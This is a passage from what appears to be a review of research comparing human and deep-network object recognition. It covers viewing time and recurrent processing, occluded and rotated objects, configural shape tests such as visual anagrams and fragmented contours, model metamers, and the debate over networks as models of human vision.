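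Unlike the human scores, the newest model scores also come from a method developed with the test sets in view. Bolya and colleagues tracked their training method's average score on six of them, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. One change, which added heavier cropping, mirror images and variations in brightness and colour, raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. Developing the method this way adapts it to the tests, even without training on any ObjectNet pictures, so the model might do less well on a collection that its developers had never used. No newer set of ordinary photographs appears to have a comparable human baseline.

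## Viewing time and recurrent processing

The experiments described so far gave people from 100 ms to 40 minutes to look at an image. If people lose their advantage over networks when they have less time, part of that advantage probably comes from what the brain does after its first pass. Many vision scientists think this later processing is recurrent, and that feedforward networks fail on hard images because they lack recurrence.

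### What a mask interrupts

Signals from the eye pass through visual areas V1, at the back of the brain, V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where neural activity indicates which object is in view. The first useful signals reach IT in roughly 100 ms. Higher areas also send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within each area influence one another.

A backward mask follows the picture through the same visual areas. In theory, the picture's feedforward pass stays ahead of the mask, but by the time feedback returns to the early areas, they are already responding to the mask. A mask should therefore disrupt later processing but not the feedforward pass.

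Masks may not separate feedforward from recurrent processing so neatly. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) describe an older, purely feedforward explanation of masking, in which the mask's signal travels through a faster channel and catches up with the picture's. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) accepts that masks can disrupt the first pass, but only at much shorter intervals than such experiments normally use. The two kinds of processing are also hard to separate in time, because feedback can affect the area immediately below within about 10 ms, as Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014) note in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*.

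Brain recordings suggest that recurrent processing continues even when viewing time is short. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, showed people rapid streams of pictures. With shorter viewing times, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, which suggests that the next picture cut it short. Information about the object's category, however, emerged later. They concluded that the brain compensates for a disrupted first wave with more recurrent processing.

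Masking effects may also reflect how difficult an image is. A mask that damaged all processing equally would still lower accuracy mostly on hard images, because people can lose some information about an easy image and still recognize it. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) showed people objects for 50 ms in 17 conditions, which included clutter, missing parts and several kinds of occlusion. Masking significantly lowered accuracy in the eight harder conditions, but not in the nine where people averaged above 90%. The conditions where masking lowered accuracy most were also those where people responded most slowly (r = 0.92). Maniquet and colleagues interpret both effects as signs of recurrence, but difficulty alone could explain them. The more convincing studies therefore also measure when the brain identifies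 the object.

### Partly hidden objects

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 people 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles, with only randomly placed patches of each object visible. Each picture appeared for 25 to 150 ms, and participants chose one of the five categories, so guessing would give 20%. Without a mask, they scored 80% when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% when only about 10% was.

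A noise mask affected accuracy on whole objects only at the shortest viewing times, but it severely reduced accuracy on partial objects at times up to 100 ms. The pattern was the same for objects behind a black surface and for unfamiliar shapes that people had never seen partly hidden. So people can recognize objects from fragments without practice on partly hidden examples of the same category.

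Tang and colleagues also used recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of people with epilepsy. Neural responses that distinguished between categories appeared later for partial objects than for whole ones, and the delay depended on which patches were visible. At one electrode, the response to an object peaked after 206 ms with one set of patches and after 248 ms with another. If the delay reflects extra processing, a mask should disrupt classification more for images with later responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by having 33 other people classify the same 650 images with masks. Masking did more to disrupt classification of images with later neural responses (r = 0.37), even after the analysis controlled for each image's difficulty.

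That correlation is more informative than the average effect of a mask, because difficulty alone does not explain it. But it is weak and accounts for only about 14% of the variation. It comes from single, noisy trials at two electrodes, and only from the category each electrode responded to most.

Rajaei and colleagues measured the delay with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. Fifteen people viewed pictures of a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 ms each, with black circles covering 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. In half the trials, a mask appeared 17 ms after the picture. For each millisecond, the team trained a simple classifier to tell from the MEG signals which of two objects the person had seen.

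| Unmasked pictures | Signals first distinguish objects | Signals distinguish objects best |
|---|---|---|
| No occlusion | 79 ms | 139 ms |
| 60% occlusion | 123 ms | 199 ms |

Masking did not significantly change these results for fully visible objects. For masked objects with 60% occlusion, the classifier's performance never rose significantly above chance. This is evidence against a purely feedforward effect of masking, which should have disrupted the signals from fully visible objects too.

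A weaker signal might also take longer to detect, even if the brain processed it just as fast. Rajaei and colleagues checked this by training the classifier on visible objects and testing it on occluded ones, and then the reverse. Both directions worked about equally well but with a shift in time, as one would expect from a real delay. A difference in signal strength should have made one direction work better than the other. At 80% occlusion, the classifier failed even without a mask, although people still named the objects more often than chance, so MEG does miss some information.

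Studies now commonly find such delays. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports delays of about 50 to 100 ms across studies of occluded objects.

### Images that monkeys solve 30 ms later

Occlusion is only one kind of difficulty, and researchers chose it because they already suspected that it required recurrence. Kar et al. (2019) instead used a network to find difficult images. People, two macaque monkeys and AlexNet identified the objects in 1,320 images, which included cluttered scenes, missing parts and ordinary photographs. The people and monkeys saw each image for 100 ms and then chose between two objects. Kar et al. selected 266 "challenge" images, on which the primates did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which they did about equally well. The two groups of images did not look obviously different.

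They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For each image, they found when a simple classifier using only the neural activity became as accurate as the monkeys. This took a median of 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. Yet the neurons began responding to the two groups within 0.2 ms of each other, and V4, an earlier area, showed no delay either, so the 30 ms difference was not due to slower transmission from the eye. The lag was still about 24 ms when the team equalized contrast and other simple image properties, and 28 ms when the monkeys viewed the images without a task.

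AlexNet's internal representation predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses at 90 to 110 ms, but less than 20% later, when the solutions to many of the challenge images emerged. This fits the idea that a feedforward network resembles the brain's first pass of visual processing.

When Kar et al. added masks, performance fell more on challenge images than on control images at viewing times from 34 to 167 ms, but not at 267 ms. The standard 200 ms trial therefore probably gives people time for much of their recurrent processing. It limits them to roughly one glance, but not to a single feedforward pass, so comparisons such as the one in 2021 were less equal in this respect than their design suggests.

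These three studies show that the brain takes longer to process hard images and that interrupting this processing impairs recognition. Recurrence is the most likely explanation, but it remains unproven because none of the studies switched off recurrent connections while leaving the first pass intact.

### The time each photograph needs

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, used viewing time to measure image difficulty. They showed 2,647 online workers photographs of 50 kinds of household objects from ImageNet and ObjectNet. Each photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and the worker then chose from the 50 category names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest of these times at which more than half of the viewers named the object correctly. The final data cover 4,771 images and 200,382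 answers.

Both datasets contain mostly easy images and very few hard ones. By the team's estimate, easy images account for nearly 90% of a model's score. In most model families, larger models did better on the easy images but hardly any better on the hard ones, so the average score can rise with little progress on the images people need more time to recognize. CLIP was the exception and also improved on the hard images.

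People found ObjectNet about as easy as ImageNet, although ObjectNet's unusual poses and settings had caused the networks of 2019 a lot of trouble. Mayo and colleagues cropped every photograph to the object, so their result concerns recognizing an object, not finding it in a cluttered room. The crops also allow a fairer human baseline than the preliminary ObjectNet figure of 95%. Twelve people in a laboratory, who saw 200 of the cropped photographs from the two datasets, were nearly 100% accurate with 10 seconds of viewing. Their accuracy is still not directly comparable with published model scores, because the team chose 50 categories that were easy to tell apart.

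The minimum viewing time is less reliable for a single image than for a whole dataset because only seven people saw each image at each duration. If 60% of all viewers could recognize an image at 100 ms, a random group of seven would fall short of a majority 29% of the time. Slow monitors also kept some images on the screen for about twice the intended 17 ms, and accuracy at that duration was half as high in the laboratory as online.

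Mayo and colleagues predicted about half of the variation in human difficulty by combining three measures of how networks handle the images: how early in training a network learns an image, how many layers it needs before its answer settles, and how easily an adversarial change alters the answer. The number of layers corresponds roughly to the time a person needs.

### Unusual poses

Even with 2.5 seconds of viewing, people could not match the best classifiers on pictures covered with stickers or shapes, so more time does not always put people ahead. Viewing time makes a much larger difference when the object is fully visible but in an unusual pose. Ollikka et al. rendered 3D models of 51 objects, including a violin, a canoe and a lawnmower, without any background. They rotated each object in 180 random ways and used a classifier, EfficientNet, to choose 51 rotated views it recognized and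 45 it did not. They added 51 upright views for comparison.

Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms, followed by a mask and a choice between two names. Afterwards, everyone repeated the task with no mask or time limit. The wrong name was usually one that EfficientNet had found plausible. Here are the accuracies in percent, where guessing would give 50:

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
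|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With unlimited viewing time, people recognized rotated objects as accurately as upright ones. At 150 ms they were still 21 percentage points ahead of the five classifiers, and they lost that lead only at 40 ms. The classifiers included CNNs and transformers, and one, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, scored only 70.1% on rotated objects.

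Choosing views that fooled EfficientNet put other networks at a disadvantage. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated views that EfficientNet recognized and 54.2% on those it misclassified. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but such poses made up nearly half of the rotated test pictures. If the two groups were weighted by how often they occur among random poses, the classifiers would average about 76%. That is higher than people's accuracy at a viewing time of 40 ms but well below their accuracy at 150 ms.

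In the condition without a time limit, people also saw both names on the screen with the picture, so they could check each name against the object, and they had already seen the same picture briefly. Comparing 40 ms with 150 ms therefore isolates the effect of viewing time better. The longer time gave a gain of nearly 19 points for rotated objects but only 8 for upright ones.

Ollikka et al. consider several reasons why extra viewing time might help. People may collect more evidence from a noisy signal, or recurrent processing within the visual system may refine the first impression. Other brain areas may also help, for instance by directing the eyes to different parts of the object. People need about 250 ms to begin an eye movement, so eye movements cannot explain the gain between 40 and 150 ms. They may well explain part of the later gain, since people took 2 seconds on average with no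 time limit.

The two Gemini models nearly matched people with unlimited time, but Gemini may have trained on pictures of the 3D models, which were available online. The language models received both names along with the picture, as people did in the condition without a time limit. On the poses that fooled EfficientNet, rewording the question lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Claude 3 Opus could score below chance because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. These language models, from 2023 and 2024, are now several generations old.

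### Errors under time pressure

If a short exposure and a mask limited people to a single feedforward pass, their errors should begin to resemble those of feedforward networks. Ollikka et al. did not find this on rotated objects. The five classifiers had much higher error consistency (κ) with each other than with people who saw the images for 40 ms. Details tended to mislead the networks, which mistook the legs of a stretcher for matchsticks, for example. People tended to fail when the overall shape was ambiguous, for example confusing a jellyfish with a lampshade.

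However, the low κ is weak evidence of different strategies, because many human answers were probably guesses. With two options, someone who recognized 40% of the objects and guessed the rest would score 70%, almost exactly what people scored at 40 ms. Guesses are right or wrong at random, so no model could reproduce the pattern. Ollikka et al. note that people's errors were less predictable than those of networks.

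Maniquet and colleagues provide better evidence, because their eight categories let them compare which wrong answers people and models gave. They counted how often people and networks mistook each category for each of the others, then correlated the human pattern with the patterns of 15 networks. For feedforward networks, the correlation was 0.30 when people saw a mask and 0.36 when they did not. Masking made people's mistakes slightly less like those of feedforward networks, even though the masked human data were, if anything, more reliable.

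No study appears to have measured κ between people and models on the same images at a series of viewing times. Doing so would test more directly whether networks resemble an early stage of human vision.

### Recurrence or depth

Several recurrent models show how extra time could help. Tang and colleagues added connections that fed the activity of one of AlexNet's top layers back into the same layer, over and over:

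h_t = f(W h_{t−1})

Here h_t is the layer's activity at step t, and f keeps the values within a fixed range. The weights W make the activity for each whole object an attractor, a state that stops changing once reached. Activity from a partly hidden object then moved towards the state for a whole one. The network identified 57% of the partial objects, significantly more than AlexNet without the added connections, and the pattern of objects it got right became more like people's as it ran. Feeding it a mask after two steps instead of 256 reduced its accuracy from 58% to 37%. Having the whole objects stored in memory may have helped the network, but further training on the same objects did not help an ordinary AlexNet at low visibility.

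Recurrence also lets a network use more computation on harder images. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision*, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) let a recurrent CNN run until its confidence reached a threshold. Its running time on each image predicted human reaction times better than feedforward networks did. An ordinary feedforward network uses the same number of steps for a clear photograph and a nearly hidden object.

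The main reply is that a recurrent network with a fixed number of steps is also a deep feedforward one. Suppose that a layer receives an input x and updates its activity three times:

h₁ = f(W h₀ + U x)
h₂ = f(W h₁ + U x)
h₃ = f(W h₂ + U x)

W and U are weights, and h₀ is the starting activity. Three successive layers that share their weights and all receive x would give the same result as one layer run three times. Tang and colleagues accept this, but point out that recurrence needs fewer units and weights, and that the number of steps need not be fixed in advance. Both are useful to a brain, which cannot add many more visual areas.

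In a study by Rajaei and colleagues, a recurrent model matched people on occluded objects, while AlexNet did much worse. But the recurrent model was a standard 152-layer ResNet redescribed as five layers with recurrent connections. It reached human accuracy after 13 recurrent stages at 60% occlusion and after 43 at 80%. The comparison is good evidence that heavily occluded objects require more processing steps, but little evidence that those steps have to be recurrent.

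Kar et al. reached a similar conclusion from their recordings. Networks with more than 20 layers solved many of the images that AlexNet could not and better predicted late activity in IT cortex. The monkeys' brains took even longer to solve the images that these networks still failed on. A small recurrent network, CORnet, also predicted the late activity better than AlexNet did. Its first passes best matched the early neural responses and its later passes best matched the late ones, a match in timing that greater depth alone does not provide.

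The five classifiers that failed on unusual poses were all large, modern networks, so depth is not a full explanation either. SigLIP, a CLIP-type model that also processes an image in a single pass, scored 84.0%, close to people's accuracy at 150 ms. Recurrence is therefore not necessary to do fairly well on these images. SigLIP's training on images with captions may have helped, though Ollikka et al. did not isolate its effect.

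Maniquet and colleagues made the most direct comparison of feedforward and recurrent networks. They tested 15 networks, including nine with recurrent connections within areas, between areas or both, and some larger feedforward networks to control for size. Accuracy rose with the number of adjustable weights (r = 0.69), and recurrence made no significant difference after controlling for size. The most accurate network was VGG16, a large feedforward CNN. Recurrent networks also did not match people's mistakes better than feedforward networks did, and among the recurrent networks, larger ones matched worse (r = −0.84). The errors of CORnet-S, a recurrent network, on the cue-conflict hybrids had also been unlike people's.

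These results are stronger evidence against existing recurrent networks than against recurrence in general. All 15 networks were small by current standards, with at most about 110 million weights, and the recurrent ones ran for only five steps. Maniquet and colleagues also trained them on clear photographs, which a network can mostly classify in one pass, so the training did little to make the recurrent connections useful for handling hidden parts or clutter. Training on images with hidden parts or clutter might reveal differences that this test could not.

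## Recognition from the overall arrangement of an object's parts

Configural shape is the arrangement of an object's parts relative to one another. For example, a circle containing two dots and a line looks like a face because of where the marks are, even though the marks themselves don't resemble eyes or a mouth. A shape-bias score does not measure configural shape, because a network might recognize a cat with elephant-skin texture from the outline of one ear. To isolate arrangement, experimenters either keep a picture's local features and move them around, or keep the arrangement and change the features.

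### Rearranged silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, altered six black silhouettes, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, in two ways. VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet, had recognized all six originals. One version rearranged each object's parts but kept most of the edges intact. The other kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten students viewed each version and wrote down what they saw. VGG-19 was scored as correct if the right label was among its five most probable.

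| Silhouettes | VGG-19 | People, 1 second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have access to local pieces of contour but not to global shape. The contrast is striking, but it rests on only six pictures and one network, and the scoring was more generous to the network. People also remarked that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their category, an answer that VGG-19 could not give. The sawtooth edge removed local information but also added misleading information, since the network's wrong answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. The result therefore shows only that local edges outweighed overall shape, and the network may still have had some access to overall shape.

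Two years earlier, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They found that CNNs trained on photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and predicted how people judge shapes. Their networks also recognized about 40% of silhouettes. Baker and colleagues got a similar result on a larger set of 40 silhouettes. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for half of them, but its mistakes suggested that it was using local contours. It labelled a porcupine "bald eagle", perhaps because spines resemble feathers, and labelled a bear drawn with straight edges as a warplane or a studio couch.

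A network can do well on ImageNet without using the overall arrangement of an object's parts. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that classifies an image by which small features occur in it, regardless of where they are. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, its top five answers included the correct label for 87.6% of images. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet. They suggested that deep networks had improved on older methods mostly through finer tuning rather than a different strategy.

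BagNet shows what classifying ImageNet requires, but other networks may work differently. The ResNet-50 that Burgert and colleagues tested on shuffled tiles lost most of its accuracy, so it must have used features larger than a tile. People lost far less accuracy, and they evidently depend much less on arrangement when the pieces still have colour and texture than when they see only a black silhouette.

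Baker and Elder (2022) made a subtler change in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves. These "Frankenstein" figures keep nearly all of the outline, but the legs may point the opposite way from the head. The change lowered human accuracy but not CNN accuracy. However, it has little effect on roughly symmetrical animals, and silhouettes omit internal parts whose positions might also matter.

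People are especially sensitive to simple relations such as "above" and "below". *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by Hummel and Stankiewicz in which people learned to identify objects made of a few connected lines. The experimenters then altered the objects in two ways. One change moved a single line from above its neighbour to below it. The other moved two lines, which altered more pixels but kept all the above/below relations the same. People often mistook the second kind of variant for the original but rarely made that mistake with the first. Networks that Malhotra and colleagues trained on the same objects mistook both kinds for the original, even after training on such relations.

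### Why training favours colour over shape

These failures could mean that networks cannot represent arrangement, or only that training seldom makes them do so. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, used very simple images to distinguish between these explanations. In one set, the first class contained wide rectangles in red or blue, and the second contained tall rectangles in green or magenta. A network could sort them by shape, colour or both. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50 and a ViT, learned colour and ignored shape, so they did no better than guessing on grey rectangles.

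When all the training rectangles were grey, small CNNs learned to tell wide ones from tall ones almost perfectly, although some other architectures failed. So, at least for the CNNs, competition from colour had caused the earlier difficulty.

Jarvers and Neumann traced this to the way networks learn. Each training step adjusts the weights for a batch of images, and an adjustment for one image also changes the network's outputs for images it represents as similar. In a network sensitive to colour, these similar images mostly belong to the same class, so the adjustments reinforce one another, whereas in a network sensitive to shape they often belong to different classes, so the adjustments conflict. The network therefore learns colour early, and learning shape afterwards would improve its outputs little. When the researchers weakened this reinforcement, networks did learn shape. It is uncertain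 how far this explanation applies to photographs, where shape and texture are much harder to define.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which local features alone cannot give the right answers. Each test item is a pair of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

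A diffusion model makes both pictures at once. At every step, it estimates which noise to remove to get a wolf, then rearranges the pieces and estimates which noise to remove to get an elephant. Combining the two estimates gradually produces pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The test has 72 pairs and nine possible answers, all animals. The score counts a pair only if the model gets both pictures right:

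configural shape score = (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs)

Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right, or 1.2%. A network that did not use the arrangement of parts would give both pictures the same answer and score zero. Unlike shape bias, the score cannot rise merely because a network relies less on texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including these four:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
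|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervised | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the ViT trained on labels solved 17, even though the two models have the same type of architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The best models came close to the human score, which Doshi and colleagues treat as an approximate baseline. People saw each picture for 750 ms, followed by a mask.

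Training on pictures with altered textures, adversarial training, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on this score. A network can thus stop relying on texture without learning to use the arrangement of an object's parts. This supports the doubts about whether shape bias measures how well a network represents shape.

The pictures are also unusual in style, since the diffusion model drew them in black paint on a grey background. A model that has trouble with paintings would score badly even if it were sensitive to arrangement. Familiarity with paintings could explain some of SigLIP's lead, since the captioned web images it trained on probably included many of them. A control with ordinary, unshared pieces in the same style would help to separate sensitivity to arrangement from familiarity with the style.

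Comparing the models' internal representations avoids part of this problem. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a model's representations were for two pictures made of the same pieces (a wolf and an elephant) and for two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, which also scored 77.8%, sharing pieces made the representations more similar. Past the middle layers, showing the same animal began to make them more similar too, and by the end sharing pieces had no effect. In a ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, sharing pieces mattered more than showing the same animal in every layer. So besides failing to name some of the pictures, the ResNet-50 represented a wolf and an elephant as similar because they had the same parts.

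### Blocking distant patches

A network might solve these puzzles using the joins between neighbouring pieces, which differ between the two pictures. But the three BagNets, whose patches can straddle the joins, scored only 1.4% to 5.5%. That makes a purely local solution unlikely, although BagNets are weak classifiers and a better network might extract more information from the joins.

Doshi and colleagues therefore also interfered with DINOv2 while it processed the pictures. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that works with a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In a chosen layer, they let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away. The score dropped sharply, most of all when they chose a middle layer. When they instead blocked exchange with nearby patches and allowed it with distant ones, the score hardly changed. They concluded that the model recognizes these objects through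 interactions between distant patches.

The first condition blocked about 95% of the image and the second about 5%, because only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. A better comparison is with the ViT that scored 23.6%, which was less affected by losing its distant patches. Some of the blocked "long-range" exchange also took place within a single puzzle piece, since two steps cover 28 pixels and a piece is 64 pixels wide. Repeating the test with a radius larger than one piece would show more directly whether the model combines different pieces.

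Across the 86 models, the configural score correlated with robustness to noise (r = 0.81) and with a tendency to classify by the object instead of the background (r = 0.76). Shape bias predicted both less well (r = 0.62 and 0.32). The models with the highest configural scores also trained on far more images than most of the others, so these correlations don't establish that sensitivity to arrangement makes a model robust.

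### Objects drawn in fragments

People can recognize a frying pan when most of its outline is missing by joining up the remaining fragments, which vision scientists call contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this in 50 people and 1,038 models. They reduced photographs of everyday objects, such as a banana, a boot and a sewing machine, to short line segments or dots placed along the contours. They made nine versions, with between 12% and 100% of the fragments that would fit. People saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and chose the object's category from twelve options. Half saw segments and half saw dots.

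The team tested the models in two ways. Those with ImageNet labels answered directly. The team also gave all 1,038 models a new final layer, fitted to 120 labelled fragment pictures for each condition. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results give roughly these accuracies, where guessing would be right 8% of the time:

| Fragments shown | People | Models with extra training | Models without it |
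|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

People gained much more from additional fragments than the models did, though individual models varied widely. Averaged over all conditions, including the intact pictures, people scored 59%, the best model with extra training scored 55%, and the best of the other classifiers scored 36%. GPT-4o, which got the same instructions as people and no extra training, came close to human accuracy.

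Among the models with extra training, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of images in the original training set (r = 0.81). Architecture mattered little by comparison, and the best CNN did slightly better than the best ViT. But 514 of the models were the team's own, and some of these had been trained on only a few hundred images. Such networks can hardly recognize anything, so including them would produce a strong correlation on almost any test of object recognition. The correlation is good evidence that more training images help, but not that they help with contour integration in particular.

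Lonnqvist and colleagues found more specific evidence by comparing segments with dots. Only segments show which way a contour runs, so an observer who joins fragments into contours should do better with them. Both people and models did, though the models' advantage was smaller on average. It tended to be larger for models with larger training sets (r = 0.59). Neuroscientists have usually attributed this ability, called contour integration, to sideways connections between neurons in the brain's first visual area. Ordinary feedforward networks have no such connections, so the ability does not require them, though the brain may still use them.

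The team also trained small ResNets on both fragmented and ordinary pictures. These networks had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, but became slightly worse at recognizing colour photographs.

People saw the pictures in order from the fewest fragments to the most, so they could have gained an advantage by learning the objects along the way. However, ten other people who saw only the most complete fragment pictures did just as well, so learning is unlikely to explain people's performance on those pictures.

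### Squares, spirals and stick figures

Geometric shapes have no texture and no familiar parts, so they test the perception of arrangement more purely than most images do. Networks once clearly failed this test. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues found that CNNs predicted how baboons perceive quadrilaterals, but not how people do. A simple symbolic model, which lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides, predicted human behaviour better.

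*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. In the original human experiment, people had to find the odd one out among several quadrilaterals. The more easily they found it, the more different it must look from the others. This gave a measure of how different each pair of eleven quadrilaterals looks to people, which Pajot and colleagues compared with the distance between the same two shapes in each network's representation. The symbolic model had a correlation of 0.68 with the human measure, and the best networks reached nearly 0.9. Every network trained on 2 billion web images did better than the symbolic model, and those trained on standard ImageNet did worse.

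A second task used 68 more varied line figures. People memorized a figure and then picked it out from six. Again, the networks with the largest training sets predicted human difficulty better than a symbolic measure, this time the length of the shortest program that draws the figure. But adding program length to the best network raised its correlation with human response times from 0.54 to 0.71, where the most any model could reach was about 0.90. The network therefore missed something about these figures that their description as a program captures.

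The third task involved 24 things, such as a giraffe, a key and a runner, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a cartoon made of a few triangles, squares and ellipses. For each picture, Pajot and colleagues ranked the pictures in another format by how close they were to it in the network's representation. The picture of the same thing had an average rank of 2.2 for the best network, a version of DINOv3, compared with 12.5 for random ordering. They assumed a human rank of 1, reasoning that people recognize all the drawings immediately, but nobody measured it under the same conditions. It is therefore plausible that the networks do worse than people, but the exact difference is unknown.

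Training data mattered most in the first two tasks, while the training method mattered most in the third, where self-supervised DINO models did best. The effects of data and method are hard to separate because different methods tend to be used with datasets of different sizes. Transformers did slightly better than CNNs in the first two tasks, but not when they were compared only with modern CNNs.

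The networks also had an advantage over the symbolic model because the team used the layer of each network that best matched the human data. Searching many layers will produce some good matches by chance. This is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.2 on quadrilaterals, but it could matter where the lead is small.

### Images that only the model recognizes

All of these experiments begin with pictures that people chose or designed. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead uses pictures determined by the model. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can look like the same yellow to a person.

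To produce a metamer for a network, the researchers show it a photograph and record the activity at one layer. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the image produces nearly the same activity at that layer. Every later layer then responds to the new image almost as it does to the photograph. If the network discards the same information as people do, the new image should also look like the photographed object to a person.

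People could usually recognize metamers made from a network's early layers. Metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognizable to them, even though the network gave these images the same label as the original. Changes to training made the metamers more recognizable but did not remove the difference between people and the network. Other networks often failed to recognize them too, which suggests that many of the image changes that don't affect a network's response are specific to that network.

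This is strong evidence that the networks' representations differ from people's, because the test can reveal a difference even when a network classifies ordinary photographs accurately. Its practical importance is less clear, since such images rarely occur unless someone searches for them. Researchers also cannot run the test in reverse by adjusting an image until it produces the same brain activity in a person, although *MAME* describes a way to search for human metamers using observers' responses.

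### Whether networks represent objects as people do

Bowers and colleagues argue that networks are poor models of human vision and that researchers have misjudged them by relying on prediction. They point out that a digital clock predicts a mechanical one perfectly but works in an entirely different way. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score average a model's predictions over many kinds of image, even when the original experiment varied the images to test a hypothesis. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test whether a model reproduces the effect of each manipulation, and they argue that networks account for almost no findings from psychology by that standard.

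One of their examples concerns the arrangement of a whole scene. People find it harder to judge whether two short vertical lines are offset when a square surrounds them, but adding more squares beside the first makes the task easier again, probably because people group the squares together and so separate them from the lines. Standard networks do not show this effect, but a model designed around grouping reproduces part of it.

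Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, draw a milder conclusion from much of the same evidence. They consider networks valuable tools and promising models of core object recognition, but not yet adequate ones. Both sides agree that the models of the time fell short, but they differ over whether that is a reason to look for other kinds of model.

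The published replies to Bowers and colleagues disagree on the same question. Schrimpf, who led the development of Brain-Score, and several co-authors object that the critics dispute the leading models without offering an alternative, and avoid the public benchmarks on which one could compete. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks because a single model can address many psychological phenomena. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological models they prefer cannot identify objects in photographs. This is a real weakness, but it does not resolve the point about the clock.

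Other replies accept the criticism but attribute the problem to how the networks are trained. Rothkopf, Bremmer and colleagues (2023), in *Models of vision need some action*, compare labelling photographs to shouting out words at a random pile of pictures. They contrast this with people, who see in order to act. In the same set of replies, Slagter suggests that networks may rely on texture and local shape because they have never had to handle objects, which requires knowing an object's overall shape. *Computational origins of shape perception* gives this some support. In its simulations, general-purpose networks learned to perceive shape from the changing views that a moving person or a newborn chick would see.

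Results from newer models contradict several of the early claims. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks have no access to global shape, which is still true of many CNNs trained on ImageNet but not of SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2. Brendel and Bethge suggested that networks had only become better at using local features, which no longer holds for the best models. It is also no longer true that networks predict human perception of quadrilaterals worse than a list of geometric properties does. More data and different training objectives were enough for the anagrams and the quadrilaterals, without the additional mechanisms that Bowers and colleagues thought networks might need to encode relations between parts.

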